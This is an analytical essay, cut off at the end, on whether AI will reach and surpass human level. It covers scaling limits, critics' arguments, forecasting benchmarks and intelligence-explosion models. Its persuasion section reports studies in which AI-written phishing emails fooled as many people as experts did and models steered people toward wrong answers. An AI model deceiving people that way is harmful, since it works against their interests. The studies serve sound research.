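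The check doesn't even have to be strict. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how a small team at the Allen Institute for AI told a model that working code contained a bug. While looking for it, the model often made some other sensible improvement. The team then had the model write up the supposed problem and solve it again from the write-up. Instead of running tests, they compared the two solutions for overlap. On a particular company's code, a smaller model trained on such material could rival or beat the model that had produced it.

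That experiment concerned training after pretraining. In pretraining itself, synthetic data had still not replaced real data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two findings are compatible because the text shortage limits pretraining, which now accounts for a smaller share of the work, while models can generate much of the material for later stages. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics.

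### Money and electricity

Investment cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. If $300 billion grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $29 trillion in five years, close to the annual output of the United States.

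Returns may disappoint investors before then. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) quotes the Stanford panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel could not find AI's economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns, and it warned that data centres were straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Many people also don't want data centres nearby, and in November 2026 American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

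These are good reasons to expect the investment factor to shrink, and algorithms may improve more slowly as a result, because researchers find better ones partly by running large experiments. But progress need not stop. If spending stayed level, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year on recent trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a given job would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A financial crash could bankrupt AI companies without ending the technology, just as many internet companies failed after 2000 while the number of internet users kept growing.

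### Dettmers on the limits of chips

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, Dettmers argues that forecasters forget that computation is physical. A chip has to bring data from its memory to the circuits that calculate. Smaller transistors help much more with calculating than with moving data, because a larger memory is also further from those circuits and therefore slower. A chip designer can easily add calculating power, but the extra power is useless if the memory can't supply data fast enough.

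Dettmers thinks that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from tricks that work only once. For example, engineers went from storing each number in 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Each halving let a chip handle more numbers at a time, but few halvings remain. He adds that steady progress generally needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply that growth at little extra cost, but now developers have to pay for all of it. He concluded that scaling had one or two years left.

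Dan Fu, an executive at the computing company Together AI, replied that developers waste much of the capacity of existing chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that designing software and hardware together could yield another tenfold gain. Fu's job is to make chips run AI faster, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the answer. The gain would equal almost six years of hardware improvement at the usual rate, but it too could happen only once, so it would only postpone Dettmers's limit.

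A more serious problem is that chips contribute the least of the three factors to growth in effective compute. If they never improved again, investment and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 7.5 a year for as long as those trends lasted. Dettmers expects little from algorithms, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal. It may be close to optimal in how efficiently it uses a chip, but it clearly needs far more data than learning requires. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as many.

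His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which requires a machine to be able to do physical work. He argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. Someone could accept everything he says about robots and still expect AI to match people at cognitive tasks.

### Whether language models are the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models cannot reach human level. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a calculation that he often uses. A model's 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, come to somewhat under 100 terabytes, and include almost all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve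 carries about two megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

A small child has already seen at least as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The comparison exaggerates the importance of sight. Most of what the eye sends is repetition, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth miss almost all of those 115 terabytes and are no less intelligent. But they hear, touch and move about, so the example doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that a mind needs contact with the world.

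He has better evidence for that claim. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the physical world is much harder to predict. The leading models' trouble with simple pictures fits this view.

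LeCun's alternative is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a simplified description of the next moment, such as a car's position and the direction in which it is turning. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste computation on details like the flutter of individual leaves. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (Cadot, 2026) reports on an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim to show that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, size cannot make up for the wrong data, but a model with a good picture of the world is still a long way from being able to do a job.

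In talks in 2023 LeCun also gave a mathematical reason why language models were doomed. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

Reasoning models often recover from mistakes by detecting that a step has failed and trying another, and agents now complete programming tasks that take people days. If a model never recovered and made an error on one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

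In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models do not learn from consequences, and that a model trained to predict text has no goal in the world by which to judge whether it did well. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton does not think language models follow this principle, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

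Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's criticism. A model trained on whether its programs pass tests has a goal and learns from the results. But that learning ends when developers freeze the model, whereas an animal keeps learning all its life. His criticism therefore still applies to continual learning, where present systems are weakest.

### Predictions of failure so far

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a panel report that included a survey of 475 researchers. TechSpot reported that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and some respondents may have taken "scaling" to mean larger models and more text, which is no longer how developers get most of their gains. The panel's list of weaknesses is less outdated than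 one might expect. The Decoder reported that it included long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. It overlaps heavily with the list that Genewein and colleagues gave in 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress, but models are still less reliable than their best answers suggest |
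| LeCun, January 2022: no model will learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun, 2023: errors will pile up and ruin long answers | Wrong for long tasks that a computer can check |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024: good public text will run out between 2026 and 2032 | On course, though developers have found partial substitutes |
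| AAAI panel, March 2025: current designs cannot learn continually | Still largely true |
| Dettmers, December 2025: progress may be reaching a plateau, with one or two years of scaling left | No plateau in 2026; the longer deadline runs to the end of 2027 |

Sceptics have mostly been wrong when they named a task AI would be unable to do, and have done better when they named something missing from the way it learns. Even so, when Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he found that most, including his own, had underestimated the pace of progress. Only the heads of AI companies had tended to be slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software around models would all keep working until 2028, and so far they have.

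*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes a more demanding test, which is whether a model produced by a single training run costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike any it has seen, including long ones that require it to work out causes. Higher scores on familiar benchmarks would not settle the matter, because both sides expect them.

### A failed method and a failed goal

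The claim that a particular method will not reach human-level intelligence is much weaker than the claim that AI will not, though headlines often treat them as the same. LeCun makes only the weaker claim. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his own approach. Sutton doubts language models but still thinks digital minds will inevitably succeed humanity. The AAAI question was only about current approaches, so the 76 percent may include people who expect another method to produce AGI within their lifetimes.

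Dettmers makes the stronger claim, since his physical limits would apply to any design. But the human brain also has to move information through space, and it does so on about 20 watts. Physical limits therefore cannot rule out human-level ability, though they might rule out reaching it with GPUs and transformers.

If present methods fall short, the delay depends on how hard it is to find better ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a pessimistic possibility in which current systems can neither become AGI nor invent a design that would, so people have to make the breakthrough themselves. Even then, AI could speed up the search by writing code and running experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help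 from AI.

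## Would progress stop at the human level?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that if some method produces a machine as able as a person, a machine more intelligent than any human would follow within decades, unless something prevented it. His argument depends on the method being extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.

Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents cannot get cleverer children by refining the procedure. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. By contrast, programmers have found ways to improve almost every program, and someone who has trained a human-level system can train it for longer or with a better algorithm. Chalmers also thought that a non-extendible method would help people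 find an extendible one, for instance by letting researchers experiment on emulated brains.

He saw two main ways to resist the argument. Human intelligence might be at or near a maximum, or people might be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves. He found neither very plausible but did not claim to have ruled them out. The argument also leaves the speed of progress largely open. An extendible method could still take decades to get from a machine that matches an average person to one that exceeds the most intelligent person.

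### Advantages of digital minds

Some improvements need no new ideas about intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve:

- **Input and output.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** Faster chips speed up each step of thinking, and more chips allow more steps at once.
- **Memory.** A model can hold far more in mind at a time than a person can, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
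- **Moving between machines.** A program can move to a better computer, or pause for a year and resume.
- **Exact copying.** A copy has everything the original has learned. A human expert's successor has to start from school.
- **Shared learning.** Copies can pool what they learn, the advantage that impressed Geoffrey Hinton.

The last of these has a limitation, because a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones. A trainee who reads a surgeon's notes does not learn what would have happened if the surgeon had cut differently. Brains may also keep some advantages, such as using less energy.

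### A research field made of copies

These advantages could carry a system past human organisations even if no single copy ever became cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence, ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts, gives a test case. With 20,000 experts it comes to 200,000 researcher-years. A person who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks puts in 1,920 hours a year, while a program can run for all 8,760. If the program also thinks ten times as fast as a person, one copy does this much in a year:

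$$\frac{8{,}760 \times 10}{1{,}920} \approx 46\ \text{researcher-years}$$

About 4,400 copies could therefore do the experts' ten years of thinking in one year. Suppose a company could afford only 100 copies at first. If the cost of running them fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget would pay for 6,400 copies three years later.

The example assumes that each copy matches an expert, not just a median adult, since a group of median adults, however large, could not do the work of a good physics department. It also assumes that the copies differ enough for additional ones to be useful. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody yet knows how much a group of them can gain from specialising as people do.

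The most doubtful assumption is that research consists only of thinking. If a fraction *s* of the ten years goes on waiting for experiments, and the copies do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes:

$$T = 10\left(s + \frac{1-s}{10}\right)\ \text{years}$$

If *s* is 30 percent, the work would take 3.7 years, and even an unlimited number of copies would need three years. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, but a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia may have to follow patients for years.

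Copies of an AI could also make up for research getting harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people takes a generation, whereas a company with spare computers could start 18 times as many copies within hours.

### What happened in chess and Go

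In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to beat a person in a tournament game. It played like an ordinary club member. Programs needed another thirty years to get from there to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, and then they kept improving. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect this share of the points:

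$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

With a gap of 700 points, the weaker player's expected score is less than 2 percent, or about four draws in a hundred games. Programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another, so the gap is approximate.

Go programs were bad for much longer and then improved faster. In 1998 a strong amateur beat one of the best programs after giving it a head start of 29 stones, a very large handicap. Ten years later a program beat a professional with a head start of nine stones, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without one. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had learned the game without any human examples. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

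Progress did not stop at the level of the best human in either game, but it was sometimes slow within the human range. A chess program reached club level in 1967, and it took decades more for one to reach champion level.

Superhuman Go programs also failed in odd ways. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo could be trapped by a slow encirclement that a good amateur would notice. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

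Games are an easy case, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and always determine who won. Even a system that learns by imitating people can become somewhat better than they are. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games between players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the move most of them would favour avoids many of those mistakes. However, when the training games came from players rated up to 1,500, the model did not clearly surpass them. Reinforcement learning has taken systems much further than imitation.

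### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks the question is confused because intelligence is not a single quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most other things. Kelly likewise expects machines to exceed people in many ways, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

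In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell answered Kelly that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, but that the argument doesn't require this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide.

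Chalmers's earlier argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it works for any specific ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming or mathematical reasoning. Each ability then needs its own evidence, and an improvement in programming may bring a large improvement in science and none in wisdom. Kelly's point is a good reason to distrust any single graph of machine intelligence, but it doesn't imply that machines will stop at the human level in any particular ability.

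Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above the human level, since every physical quantity is finite. The question is fair, but finiteness gives no reason to put the limit near it. Speed is also finite, and aeroplanes are much faster than human runners.

In 2017 he wrote that AI's performance was not growing exponentially, and that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. That claim looks weak now. He is right that no measure captures all of intelligence, but the length of software task that AI can complete has recently doubled in less than four months.

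### Trade-offs

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned Kelly's remarks about specialists into a general principle. In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine a superorganism fitter than every other creature in every environment. It would have to survive heat like a deep-sea bacterium, reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature but not build it, because what helps in one environment usually hurts in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, and that specialists will always beat a mind that tries to do everything.

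Hoel takes the idea from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These prove that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an advantage on some problems always comes with an equal disadvantage on others. But nearly all possible problems are patternless, like predicting the next digit in a random list, and nobody needs to solve them. An algorithm can therefore be better at every problem people care about and worse only at problems that never come up. Hoel admits that the theorems cover this unrealistic range and relies on the looser principle instead.

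A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite trade-offs. Trade-offs constrain only a mind that is already as good as its resources allow, and human brains probably aren't that good. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* lists some of the reasons. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on a limited supply of food, and evolution selected it for getting along in a group and having children, not for physics. A machine has none of these constraints. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what strong trade-offs would produce.

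A machine can also avoid some trade-offs by separating tasks that conflict. If careful checking interferes with free invention, a program can do them at different times or run a copy of itself for each. Hoel later added that he expected to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thought true superintelligence impossible. His principle doesn't explain why trade-offs would allow human-equivalent AI but rule out superintelligence.

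### Concepts that nobody has had yet

A more specific obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner suggests that systems trained on human writing inherit human concepts and cannot form fundamentally new ones. For example, a modern language model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, today's fast progress on tests may come from mastering what people already know, and could slow sharply once systems have learned it.

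The example is weaker than it looks, because no individual human got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took many people, more than two centuries and many measurements. A fairer test would let thousands of copies of the AI run experiments and write textbooks for their successors.

Some evidence also suggests that machines can form their own concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues found ideas in the self-taught chess program AlphaZero that did not appear in human play. They showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving similar ones. In mathematics, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that was new to a specialist. But chess and mathematics require no contact with the physical world, and Lerchner's argument concerns concepts like "force", which people drew from observation, so the barrier may well hold for a system that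 only reads.

Genewein and colleagues think such a barrier could cap a single system near the human level while large groups of copies still went far beyond it. Systems that learn by acting might get past the barrier altogether, but they would have to test new ideas against reality, and faster computers do not speed up chemical reactions or cell growth. That would slow progress to the pace of experimental science without stopping it.

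### Limits on any mind

Some limits apply to every possible intelligence. No signal travels faster than light, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and nobody can predict the weather months ahead from imperfect measurements. These limits mean a superintelligence could not know or do everything, but they do not suggest that people are already close to reaching them.

Energy use gives a rough idea of how far the brain is from the limits of physics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Common estimates put the number of signals between the brain's neurons at around 10¹⁵ a second. Even if each signal were equivalent to erasing a thousand bits, the brain would be using thousands of times the minimum energy.

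Complexity is a more practical limit, because it can make a large gain in computing power almost useless. A puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible answers. If the only way to solve it is to try them all, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle just ten more choices. Machines could therefore be far more powerful than people but only slightly better at some problems. Other problems can be solved by a clever method that avoids most of the search, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

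### *AI as Normal Technology*

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for expecting little progress beyond the human level, at least where it would matter most. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades while people stayed in charge.

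Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about speed. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations adopt them. Electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, most used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, and experiences like that make hospitals cautious.

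All this concerns AI's effects, and a superhuman system could exist long before hospitals trusted it. In the essay's separate argument about ability, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people use tools. They therefore compare AI with a group of trained people using computers, including AI. They think a machine could far outperform such a group at few real tasks, because human limitations rarely matter as much in them as in chess.

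Chess shows how this comparison can change. For some years after 1997, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. As programs improved, the human partner added less and less. Genewein and colleagues mention that superintelligence could be defined as a system that does no better with the help of a large group of people than it does alone. If the AI supplies nearly all of a team's ability, the team's success is not evidence that people have kept up with AI.

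Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that some tasks involve error that no amount of intelligence can remove, because chance plays a large part in the outcome. They think people are already close to the limit on some of these tasks. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

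### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Even a perfect forecaster cannot score zero. If an event's true chance is *p*, the best possible average is:

$$p(1-p)$$

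For events with a true chance of 10 percent, the limit on a forecaster's score is 0.09. Nobody knows the true chances of real events, so we can't tell from a score alone how close a forecaster is to the limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In early results that *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites, superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best models about 0.122 (lower is better). In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up with superforecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The three researchers themselves projected late 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence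 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A month later *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on ForecastBench were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but called the benchmark relatively easy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had matched superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events, but the margin was too small to rule out chance.

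Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute adjusts for the gap statistically, but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and the systems could see prediction-market prices, which one earlier model had copied almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The superforecasters had not either, so this is not evidence that people forecast better.

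Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. The table gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
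|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. The best professionals still had an advantage, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with an AI forecasting company.

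Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. When they made it, the bots were losing badly. AI has since drawn level with trained people without clearly passing them, which could mean either that people are near the limit or that AI is on its way past them. The next few seasons should help show which. There is already some reason to doubt that people are at the limit, because a superforecaster working alone can't be there if teams reliably do better.

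These tests cover sport, share prices and the weather as well as geopolitics, and mostly concern the next few months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to or better than top human forecasters on standard questions, but he lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a stock-market crash, as an open problem. He also points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that was no more accurate could still be much more useful to someone who needed a thousand forecasts by tomorrow.

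### Persuasion

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest persuasion experiments. In a study published in early 2025, about 26,000 Americans read political messages written by 24 language models of widely varying size. The largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, which looked like a ceiling. In a second study, published in *Science* that December, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a written message did, and further training to persuade increased a model's effect by up to 51 percent. The apparent ceiling had applied to short written messages, not to persuasion in general. The most persuasive models worked mainly by making many factual claims, and they tended to be less accurate.

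Comparisons with trained people are rarer. In an earlier experiment with 4,955 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, were about as persuasive as those of professional political persuaders, and more persuasive on some issues.

None of these experiments tests the prediction properly, because the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this criticism of earlier studies. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in 2025 with an online quiz that paid people for correct answers. A human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. People followed the model's advice about 68 percent of the time and the humans' about 60 percent, and they earned less when the model argued for wrong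 answers. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no training in persuasion.

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues compared AI with human experts by testing fraudulent emails on 101 people. Generic emails got 12 percent of recipients to click a link. The rate was 54 percent both for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient and for emails that an AI had researched and written by itself.

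In both cases people were deceived into acting against their interests, but the stakes were a small bonus or a click. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to test it. The available evidence suggests that AI is better than ordinary people at this kind of persuasion and was level with experts by 2024. No one knows whether it can do much better than an expert con artist. But even with the same success rate, a program could deceive far more people, because a con artist can talk to only a few at once.

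## Could AI that does AI research go far beyond people?

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on repetition. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better at designing machines than the one before.

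The third premise of Chalmers's argument about superintelligence is that once there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be AI far more intelligent than any person, unless something prevents it. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

Without that assumption, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is almost 11 times as good as the first. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

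### A simple growth model

Let *A* be the ability of AI, and let *A′* be the speed at which it rises. The simplest model of AI improving itself is:

$$\frac{A'}{A} = c\,A^{k}$$

The left side is the growth rate, and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *k* is the boost from automated research minus the drag from harder problems. Suppose that each time AI's ability doubles, it does twice as much research, a boost of 1, but the same percentage improvement takes 1.41 times as much research, a drag of 0.5. Then *k* is 0.5, and each doubling speeds up growth by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.41.

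Each doubling then takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take:

$$1 + 2^{-k} + 2^{-2k} + \dots + 2^{-9k}\ \text{years}$$

| *k* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

If *k* is positive, each doubling of ability is quicker than the last, and the equation eventually reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. When *k* is 0.5, this takes about 3.4 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity, since some limit would intervene first. If *k* is negative, each doubling is slower than the last, but progress doesn't stop. Even when *k* is −0.5, ability grows sixteenfold in just over seven years. AI could therefore go far beyond people without an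 explosion, particularly if companies kept adding chips, which the model leaves out.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems arrive in generations. Ord proves that if every generation takes at least some fixed time, there can be no singularity, however large the gain from each generation. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a training run can take three months or more. In the first row of the table, every doubling from the sixth onwards takes less than three months. One generation could bring several doublings, so progress could still be faster than exponential.

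### Harder problems

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires a kind of growth that would need very strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies that evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to appear, and physical limits to interfere. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

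The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which covered industries from farming to computer chips. They estimated that sustaining Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Over the same forty years, chips went through 20 such doublings, a gain of about a million times, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. The drag in the model is therefore only about 4.2 ÷ 20, or 0.2. Better chips did not create more human researchers, so companies had to keep hiring. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, a million-fold improvement could have increased their number far more than 18-fold.

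The boost would still have been less than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and chip factories take years to build. But Bloom's figure alone does not make *k* negative. Thorstad is right that the case for an explosion needs positive evidence, but the drag in computer chips is not strong evidence against one.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the ratio of the boost to the drag, which must exceed 1 for *k* to be positive. The central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

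### Why the sign is hard to measure

The boost and the drag may be close in size, so a small error in either could change the sign of *k*. Historical data make them hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the compute for experiments each grew about threefold a year. If research done by AI works like research done by people, that puts the ratio at about 1, right on the boundary.

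They then ask how much more research a better model makes possible. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Algorithms that need 2.7 times less compute raise the index by about 6.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, those 6.5 points must raise research effort more than 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point.

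The measured figure is lower. From February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, the index for its models rose by 16 points. By 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the work, and they think the gain from each point is rising.

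Better estimates would require AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that companies track the automation of their own research in a standard way, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be much less reliable.

### The faster-thinking dog

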